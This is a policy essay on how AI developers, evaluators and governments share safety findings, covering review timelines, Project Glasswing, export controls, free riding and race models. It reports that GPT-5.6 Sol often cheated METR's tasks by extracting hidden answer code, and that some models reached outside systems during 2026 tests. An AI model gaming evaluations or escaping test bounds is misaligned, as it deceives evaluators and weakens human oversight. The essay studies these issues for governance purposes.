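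Their results were hard to interpret. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, the American institute found that o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model solved 35%. On the British institute's easier tasks, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* cautions that a version better at using tools might have scored higher on many of the tests. OpenAI received the findings before it released o1 on 5 December, but the public, including OpenAI's competitors, did not see them until 18 December.

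A short review limits how confident testers can be that a safeguard works. If none of *n* independent attempts gets past it, they can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 failed attempts, the rate could still be 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they need 3,000 failed attempts, which takes 15 days for a team that can check 200 a day. If the developer retrains the model on day ten, the testers have to start again. Even 3,000 failed attempts may make the safeguard look stronger than it is, because the formula applies only if every attempt is equally likely to work, and real attackers learn from each failure.

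More time for review doesn't solve every problem. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, when it discarded those attempts. METR trusted none of these figures and relied partly on other test results from OpenAI. A competitor that saw only the 11.3-hour estimate would have badly misunderstood the evidence.

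Redactions do the most damage when they hide the evidence behind a conclusion. In its autumn assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most influenced its view of the risk were redacted. Anthropic had also removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Outsiders therefore can't check an important part of METR's reasoning.

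A report without redactions can be as hard to check as a redacted one. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research had no redacted passages for METR to judge, but according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring. Readers need a list of the missing evidence as well as marks where text was cut. An evaluator who has seen everything can also state whether the missing evidence made the risk look higher or lower.

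Many outside reviews come too late to affect a release. METR published its reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report 67 and 83 days after the report. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Someone reading a review before release doesn't have that evidence and should be less confident.

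### A sample exchange over 30 days

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants comments on a new model from a government institute, an independent evaluator and the safety teams of two competitors. The institute and the evaluator get the model and the full review. The competitors get an eight-page summary, because they can point out most mistakes in the testing without using the model.

| Day | What happens |
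|---|---|
| 1 | The developer freezes a candidate version. The institute and the evaluator start testing it, with and without filters. |
| 4 | The competitors' named safety staff receive the summary. |
| 5–12 | All the readers send questions, and the developer answers within two working days. |
| 14 | Objections are due. The evaluator tries to reproduce the serious ones. |
| 15–21 | The developer fixes confirmed problems and produces a final version. |
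| 22–27 | The institute and the evaluator repeat the most important tests on that version. |
| 28 | The developer's safety committee decides, and records its answer to each objection. |
| 30 | This is the earliest possible release date. |

The summary leaves out the model's name, its scores on commercial tasks, how the developer trained it, any hazardous answers and the planned release date. It keeps the subjects tested, the number and length of the conversations, how often attacks worked with and without filters, and the remaining risks. It also lists what the developer removed, with a reason for each item. The only date the developer gives competitors is the deadline for their comments. They must not see this timetable, and the developer shouldn't always release its models on day 30, or competitors could work out the release date.

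One competitor asks whether the tests for biological misuse, in which 2% of attacks worked, included long conversations. The developer replies that most of the tests had three turns or fewer. The other competitor asks how much computing power the training took, and the developer refuses to say because the answer would reveal more about its business than about safety. A third question, whether the training data included certain virology papers, concerns both safety and the developer's business. The developer gives the answer only to the evaluator, who tells the competitors only whether it removes the concern.

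On day 13, the first competitor objects that similar filters on its own models often fail after about 20 turns. It describes the pattern without giving the exact prompts. The evaluator runs 500 long conversations and gets a dangerous answer in 45 of them, or 9%. The developer retrains the filter to consider the whole conversation. On the final version, the evaluator gets a dangerous answer in five of 500 conversations, or 1%, although with so few cases the true rate could be above 2%.

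The developer still has to decide whether 1% is low enough. The competitor can't stop the release, and its objection extends the timetable only if the evaluator confirms it. If the developer goes ahead, it has to give its reasons in writing, and the evaluator can publish its disagreement on the day of release. If the competitor believes that people could die, it can take its evidence to the government institute immediately.

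If the developer changes the model again after day 27, the evaluator repeats the long conversations before release, even if that takes more than 30 days. After release, the developer tells both competitors which fix worked, and the one that raised the objection can use it to repair its own filters.

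## Disclosing a dangerous capability

A safety review can turn up something too urgent for a 30-day exchange of comments. Suppose a developer's new model breaks into a simulated bank network without human help. The developer then has five decisions to make:

1. Is the finding solid?
2. Who hears about it first?
3. How much detail does each recipient get?
4. How long do defenders have before the public knows?
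5. Does the release wait?

A second team can check the finding by repeating the test and comparing the result with what people can already do using released models and ordinary tools. A model that finds only the software flaws a free scanner would find adds little danger. But checking takes time that defenders could use to prepare. The developer can avoid most of this delay by sending a government evaluator an early warning, marked as unconfirmed, while its own staff repeat the test.

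The other four decisions affect each other. A warning sent to 50 organisations will probably leak sooner than one sent to five, so the developer can't count on keeping it secret for long. If the developer releases the model on schedule, defenders get almost no head start, however good the warning was.

### Where the norms come from

Most of the customs for disclosing a dangerous capability come from software security. A researcher who discovers a flaw tells the software's maker in private, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May progress report on the company's search for software flaws, gives the usual deadline as 90 days after discovery. If the maker releases a fix sooner, researchers publish around 45 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. The deadline stops a maker from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing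 it.

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text, in stages during 2019. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so in February it released only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between stages, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse and studied how to detect machine-written text. By November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

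Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to get attention. The lack of misuse seemed to support them, though the result would have looked much the same if OpenAI's caution had worked. The bigger problem was that other people could build the model too. In August 2019, two graduate students published their own copy of the full-size version, about three months before OpenAI released the original. A staged release lets a developer see how people use a weaker model before it releases a stronger one, but only until someone else releases a similar model.

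### Why a capability is harder to disclose than a flaw

The owner of flawed software can usually repair it, and the danger is largely over once most users have installed the repair. Often nobody can patch a dangerous AI capability this way. If a model can help design a pathogen, its developer can add filters, but those filters don't affect other companies' models. Other defences, such as better screening of DNA orders or new vaccines, depend on many organisations and can take years. Cyber capabilities are easier to address because a model that is good at finding software flaws also identifies what to fix.

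An announcement also shows competitors and hostile governments that the capability is achievable. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) says defenders have more time if attackers don't know that the capability exists, or if they know but can't get a model that has it. A public announcement ends the first condition, and theft of the model, an open release or another developer's success ends the second. Still, a developer would struggle to get dozens of companies to repair their software quickly without telling them why.

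Biology may also be harder than cybersecurity because biological misuse is rare, and government and industry have no established way to exchange information about it. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, points out that cyberattacks, by contrast, are common and fairly predictable, and that defenders already have organised ways to share information about them.

### Proposals for telling the government first

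O'Brien and colleagues based their proposal for reporting dual-use capabilities loosely on the software rules, and developed it through interviews with 66 experts. It has three roles. A finder, who may be the developer, a hired evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher, discovers the capability and reports it to a coordinator, preferably a government office. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders before the public is told. Defenders are anyone who can reduce the danger, such as security agencies, other AI companies or firms that make DNA to order.

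In one of their invented examples, a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Government agencies and the developer then use the model to find and repair flaws in infrastructure. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect. This outcome depends on defenders having a full year and on someone repairing the flaws the model finds. In 2026, real defenders had less time, and flaws were repaired less reliably.

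People who find a dangerous capability also have reasons to stay silent, so some proposals would make reporting compulsory. IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* proposes that Congress require developers of advanced models to send the results of dual-use tests to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting safety-critical information to other companies and civil society as well as government.

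The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, which took an Anthropic product off the market in June 2026. A developer may hesitate to confide in a department with that power. A coordinator with no power over releases would probably get franker reports, but would have to persuade other agencies to act on them. Gold Eagle doesn't fill this role because it takes reports of software flaws, not of what a model can do.

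### What the biological tiers let a company say

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (18 March 2025) divides the contents of a biological evaluation into three tiers by audience. Tier 1 is for the public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers. Tier 3 is for people directly responsible for preventing harm. Under this scheme, a company should share information more widely only if it is highly confident that doing so won't help anyone cause harm or draw attention to a way of causing it.

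In a hypothetical trial, a developer asks 100 biology graduates to work out why laboratory procedures failed. Those with the developer's new model solve 60% of the problems, and those with only a web search solve 35%. The testers also discover a jailbreak that makes the model give dangerous instructions about a particular virus.

| Tier | Who hears | What the developer could say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | It ran a controlled trial with 100 biology graduates, and the model raised their success rate from 35% to 60%. It rates the risk as high before safeguards and medium after. It adds a harmless sample question and the trial's limitations. |
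| 2 | Agencies, trusted researchers, other developers | It explains which steps towards a weapon the model helped with, how the trial worked in full, and how testers got the best results from the model. It can warn that a jailbreak exists without naming the model or the method. |
| 3 | The model's developer and evaluator, companies that deploy it, security agencies | It gives the wording of the jailbreak, the virus concerned, the private test questions and the relevant training data, but only to those who need them to make a decision. |

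The public might learn much less than this. Several categories depend on the result, and if a model has crossed a danger threshold, its developer may publish little more than an overall risk level. The 60% would then move to Tier 2. But if a company claims that its model can't do something dangerous, some experts want it to publish more than usual so that outsiders can check the claim. The public would therefore get the fullest reports about the least dangerous models, and an unusually short report could be a sign that the model is dangerous.

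Competitors may need the jailbreak in Tier 3, since it could work on their models too. The brief doesn't list competitors as recipients, though it allows wider sharing once the developer has fixed the weakness or after a preset time, such as 12 months. The FMF's information-sharing agreement, announced the same month, does let members exchange jailbreaks. The two documents are compatible if a competitor with the same weakness counts as someone who needs the information to make a decision. The FMF should say whether it does, because a competitor's model could otherwise stay exposed for a year.

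Companies sometimes withhold more than they need to. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report contained useful details that the others left out. If one company could safely publish a detail about its methods, the other two probably could as well.

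### Mythos Preview goes to selected defenders

Anthropic faced all five decisions in spring 2026. Its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

On 7 April, in an announcement also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it would not make the model generally available and would give it to defenders instead. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic chose this approach because it expected similar models to spread soon, possibly to people who would not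 use them safely, and it wanted defenders to repair as much as they could first. It also said it still had to develop safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs.

By the time the public heard about the model, many partners had been using it for several weeks, and Anthropic had been discussing it with US officials. The partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic and are fellow members of the FMF. Anthropic gave them the model so they could secure software, not so they could review whether it was safe to release, but they could still see how capable it was.

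Anthropic published technical details only for flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published a hash, a short code computed from the flaw's description. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the description hasn't changed. This is a good safeguard against a company inventing its discoveries afterwards, but it doesn't show how serious the flaws are.

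Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2 June 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Early access also benefits the companies that receive it commercially, and most of the first partners Anthropic named were among the largest companies in the world. Aspen Digital has called for public rules on who qualifies, instead of ad hoc or preferential releases. Anthropic argues that repairing its partners' software protects the many people who rely on it. That is a strong reason to include Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but a weaker one for choosing one large bank over its rivals. In October Anthropic moved closer to Aspen Digital's proposal by introducing three levels of access, each with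 its own entry requirements. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the first level. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet members of the least restricted level.

Other critics thought the whole project was marketing. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called it "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic cites outside results that suggest the model's abilities were real. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox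 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

The critics have a better case on severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and so has an interest in the subject, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own records.

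### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 and a more restricted model, Fable 5, on 9 June, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. A week earlier, the company had written that it did not have safeguards robust enough to make Mythos-level abilities generally available, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. It now said that Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Its own staff, outside organisations and the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards.

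On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, Fortune (2026) reported. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The government's letter didn't explain its concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak. Officials had then asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, and Amodei had refused.

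The two sides disagreed about whether the finding was serious. Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. According to the company, other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among those with the same level of ability. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law that requires a fair process and technical evidence. It said the government had so far given it evidence only verbally.

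Under software disclosure rules, whoever found the jailbreak would have told Anthropic first. Amazon competes with Anthropic, sells access to its models and was a Glasswing partner, so it knew whom to contact there. It is unclear whether Amazon did so. A company that believes lives are at risk should go to the government, but it can tell the developer the same day. Developers will be warier of letting competitors examine their models if a private report can get a product recalled before its developer has seen the evidence.

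White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts thought such a guarantee might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. By then Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak and was working with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a shared way to rate how serious jailbreaks are.

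The episode annoyed people who otherwise disagree about AI. A legal software company with developers in Canada sued the government, and four House members from both parties asked for the order's legal basis. Dean Ball, who was the main author of the administration's 2025 AI action plan and was about to join OpenAI, said the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". The government could have told the public what standard the models had failed to meet, even if it had evidence that it couldn't safely reveal.

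### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. Officials wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

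*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with around 20 organisations. Fortune (2026) noted that the company described its cooperation as voluntary but had not planned to restrict the model. OpenAI also said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

OpenAI judged that the model was not dangerous enough to hold back. The Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reports that Sol, the strongest version, stayed below the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI said it chose a phased release partly because such tests can't cover everything people might do with the model.

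Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the launch of GPT-5.6 after technical testing and talks with OpenAI. The model became public on 9 July, 13 days after its preview began. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, describes it as the first US frontier model to go through a government access process before release.

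Outsiders know very little about what the 13 days achieved. OpenAI did not name the organisations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* reports that OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and got feedback, but that the criteria for approval were unclear. Anthropic had drawn complaints about its secrecy, but it had named its main partners and was publishing running totals of flaws found and fixed. OpenAI and the government could have published similar totals with little risk, since attackers can't use a total to work out where to look.

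### Whether defenders had enough time

As of 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had one before the end of the month, at least by one measure. GPT-5.6 Sol performed competitively with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well models develop attacks, while generating about a third as much text. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to its first outside users 80 days after Anthropic's April announcement and to the public after 93 days, just past the usual 90 days for fixing a software flaw.

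GPT-5.6 came with safeguards, but users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, which gives defenders more to fear. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber capabilities, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025, according to Just Security. Counting from 7 April, defenders could expect an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. Distillation may have helped narrow the gap. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, has said that China's Moonshot AI distilled Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model.

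Anthropic's public record of the flaws its models have found in open-source software shows how many of them maintainers fixed in that time. The May figures come from a copy that Openwall (2026) preserved, the September figures from Garrity, and the November figures from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. The September number of reports is the sum of two of Garrity's categories.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Patched, by Anthropic's count | Share patched |
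|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 8 September | about 2,300 | 421 | 18% |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Critics use a lower figure than Anthropic's 629 fixed flaws. VulnCheck counted the individual entries in Anthropic's ledger and found 217 flaws listed as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4% (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied, while the 217 includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger.

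VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes between 8 September and 2 November, but Anthropic's broader count rose by 208 over the same period. Repairs had not stalled, but reports were arriving more than ten times as fast.

Patching is also slow by the broader count. Even if all 629 patched flaws were among the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, at least 60% of those 1,596 would still have been unpatched on 2 November, more than five months later. At the autumn's pace of about 115 fixes a month, maintainers would need over three years to deal with the other 4,458 reports.

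Many of those reports won't need a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 straight to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. Even if half of the outstanding reports are mistakes or duplicates, the rest would still take more than a year and a half.

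Large companies probably did much better at fixing flaws, because they can change their own code without waiting for a volunteer. The ledger leaves out repairs that Anthropic's partners made to their own software. CNA reports that the partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, but that figure doesn't show how many they fixed. By late May, companies had used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

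VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two so far. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic overstated the danger. The low number could also mean that the early warnings worked, and the count leaves out flaws that are still secret.

Early access seems to have given big software companies a head start and most volunteer maintainers too little help. Keeping the model private for a few more months would not have changed much, because the maintainers were short of people as well as time. By May, some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a similar shortage at Anthropic, which had found over 29,000 possible flaws by 8 October but had reviewed only about 6,000.

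Holding reports back is also risky. By September, maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic told them, so somebody else had found those flaws first, and the next person to find one might be an attacker. A better plan is to report the worst flaws immediately and hold minor ones until the maintainer has time. Developers could also spend more on the people who repair the flaws. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it set aside up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits can pay for writing repairs as well as finding flaws, but a maintainer still has to check each repair before releasing it.

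## Making firms contribute honestly

Most exchanges of safety information between AI developers depend on companies disclosing things they could keep to themselves. A developer that finds a jailbreak can fix its own model, tell no one, and still receive its competitors' warnings. Economists call this free riding, and it is hard to detect because outsiders can't easily tell a company that has found nothing from one that is hiding what it found.

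### When contributing pays

Suppose six companies belong to a sharing group. In each period, say three months, a company that contributes gives up 2 units of value in staff time, legal review and competitive advantage, and each of the other five gains 1. If everyone contributes, each company gains 5 and gives up 2, for a net gain of 3. A company that stops contributing while the others continue still gains 5 and gives up nothing. If the group lasted for only one period, each company would do better by not contributing, whatever the others did, and all six would end up with 0 instead of 3.

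A group that lasts can punish free riders by excluding them. Let δ be the weight a company gives to the next period compared with this one, so that with δ = 0.9 a benefit three months away counts for 90% of the same benefit today. A company that always contributes gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

If the other firms notice a free rider at once and exclude it permanently, it gets 5 in the first period and nothing afterwards. A firm therefore does at least as well by contributing when 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 0.4.

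Now suppose the others catch a free rider with a chance of only one in four each period. It gets 5 now and has a three-in-four chance of still being a member next time, so the value of free riding, *V*, satisfies *V* = 5 + ¾δ*V*. That gives *V* = 5 / (1 − ¾δ). Contributing pays when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 / (1 − ¾δ).

Multiplying out gives 3 − 2.25δ ≥ 5 − 5δ, so δ must be at least 2/2.75, or about 0.73.

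Both results follow from one formula, δ ≥ *c* / (*c* + *qS*), where *c* is the cost of contributing, *q* is the chance of catching a free rider and *S* is what a contributing member gains each period. If *q* starts at one in four, doubling it lowers the threshold for δ from 0.73 to 0.57. Halving the cost of contributing instead lowers the threshold more, to 0.5, because it also increases *S*. A standard form that lawyers have approved in advance may therefore encourage honest contributions more than stricter monitoring would.

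A developer's δ depends on both how much it discounts future income and the chance that the group will still matter next period. Discounting alone would not push δ below the 0.73 threshold, since no large company discounts its income by 27% every three months. But a developer that sees a 30% chance of pulling decisively ahead by next period, or of a new law replacing the group, has a δ of at most 0.7 and would free ride.

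The calculation leaves out several practical problems. Exclusion also hurts the companies that impose it, because they lose the excluded member's future warnings and leave it more likely to have an accident that damages the whole industry. A member that expects to be forgiven has little reason to fear exclusion. A company can also stay in the group by sharing trivial jailbreaks and withholding serious ones, while an honest company that finds nothing for six months may appear to be withholding its findings.

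Members also don't all gain equally. If the leading developer already knows most of what the others send, each of their contributions might be worth only 0.3 to it. It would then receive 1.5 for a cost of 2, and contributing would not be worthwhile however patient it was. However, the calculation omits the benefit to a company when its own warning prevents an accident at a competitor.

### Whether knowing more about competitors makes a race safer

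To catch free riders, a group has to know a good deal about its members' capabilities and findings, but that knowledge may itself be dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They found that the race can become more dangerous as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, or even about their own.

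Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a competitor succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

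Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. For each condition, they calculated the safety levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own level.

Suppose two teams compete with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, and neither knows its own capability. Cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning, but the gain never exceeds its loss from the added risk of disaster. Both teams therefore choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

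If each team knows its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/2. Weak teams take more risks because they would otherwise be unlikely to win. The stronger team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead over the other team, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is only 0.2 ahead chooses a level of only 0.2. In three-quarters of races, the lead is smaller than 1, and the overall risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

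The table adds two further cases, worked out from the same formulas.

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Six teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 67% | 71% | 72% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Comparing these figures is informative, though they are not forecasts of real accidents. Going from two teams to six raises the risk in all three conditions, and what the teams know matters much less when there are six. In the last row, where teams are less hostile and capability matters less, public information is safer than private information, an exception that Armstrong and colleagues noted.

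The model also assumes that the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A measure called decisiveness determines how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 1, a team whose score is 0.5 higher than its competitor's wins 62% of the time. At 6, it wins 95% of the time.

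When luck also affects who wins, public information about capabilities is usually safer than private information. Competitors have less reason to race if they discover they are far apart, but they cut corners on safety if they discover they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead nearly settles the outcome. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, this happened when decisiveness, a measure of how strongly a lead determines the winner, was above about 6. As in the earlier model, complete ignorance is at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

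They also studied races in which the loser can cause a disaster too. In these races, each side takes fewer precautions because part of the benefit goes to its competitor. This version fits AI better than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster, since models from several companies reached outside systems during tests in 2026, when none of those companies had won the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples include an arms race caused by ignorance. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Credible information might have prevented that build-up. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, the United States saw that it was only slightly behind and sped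 up its own programme. The examples illustrate the theory but can't test it, because both decisions had many other causes.

It is unclear how decisive the race between AI companies is. Customers switch between models, and several developers earn large revenues at once, so a lead of a few months rarely determines the outcome. But a company that expects AI to speed up AI development may believe that a small lead will soon become permanent, and it will then act as if the race were decisive, whether or not that is true.

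Sharing news of progress can raise the risk, but sharing safety methods lowers it by reducing the performance that teams give up to be safe. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, giving every team a method that halves this loss for a given level of safety has the same effect as doubling μ. For two teams with *e* = 1, doubling μ from 2 to 4 lowers the risk from 33% to 8% when each team knows only its own capability, and from 42% to 23% when capabilities are public.

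That is a good reason for a sharing group to exchange attacks, fixes and test methods freely but to keep scores, training plans and release dates private. It also means a group should check members' honesty through an outside organisation that sees their progress and reports only whether they kept the rules. Any agreed slowdown should be checked the same way, because verifying one requires somebody to know how far each company has got.

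Making safety measures easier to adopt doesn't guarantee safer AI, however. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore whether sharing a safety breakthrough with every developer always makes systems safer. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical research alone may not be enough, and that people also have to think about how to deploy and govern it. For example, a company might use a better monitor to justify giving its agents access to more sensitive systems.

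A leader could also attach conditions to what it shares. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the competitor that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side complies because it would lose by breaking the pact, though whether this works depends on how far ahead the leader is. Between companies, a promise to give up a technology would also be an agreement to limit output, which carries antitrust risk.

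### Peer review among nuclear operators

American nuclear utilities have reviewed each other for more than four decades through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. They accepted oversight because they recognised that what any one utility does affects them all, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants.

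The fullest recent account is the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO wrote the part about its own work, so the description of its procedures is more reliable than its praise of them.

About 18 to 25 experts, many of them from other utilities, visit a plant for a full review. They examine operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection and emergency preparation, and watch the control room crew handle simulated accidents. The team gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and explains the results to the utility's chief executive in person. A smaller team visits about two years later, and INPO staff follow the plant's data between visits.

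INPO can't fine anyone or shut a reactor, but a bad score still has consequences:

- **Insurance.** Members have told INPO to give its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the insurer they own together, and the results affect what they pay.
- **Embarrassment in front of peers.** Chief executives have to attend a meeting about the plant evaluations, as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported.
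- **Escalation.** If a member doesn't act, INPO's chief executive goes to the member's chief executive and then to its board. INPO can finally suspend the member.
- **The regulator.** If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility hasn't reported it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out.

Chief executives' personal attention may matter most. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at the company's two nuclear units but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

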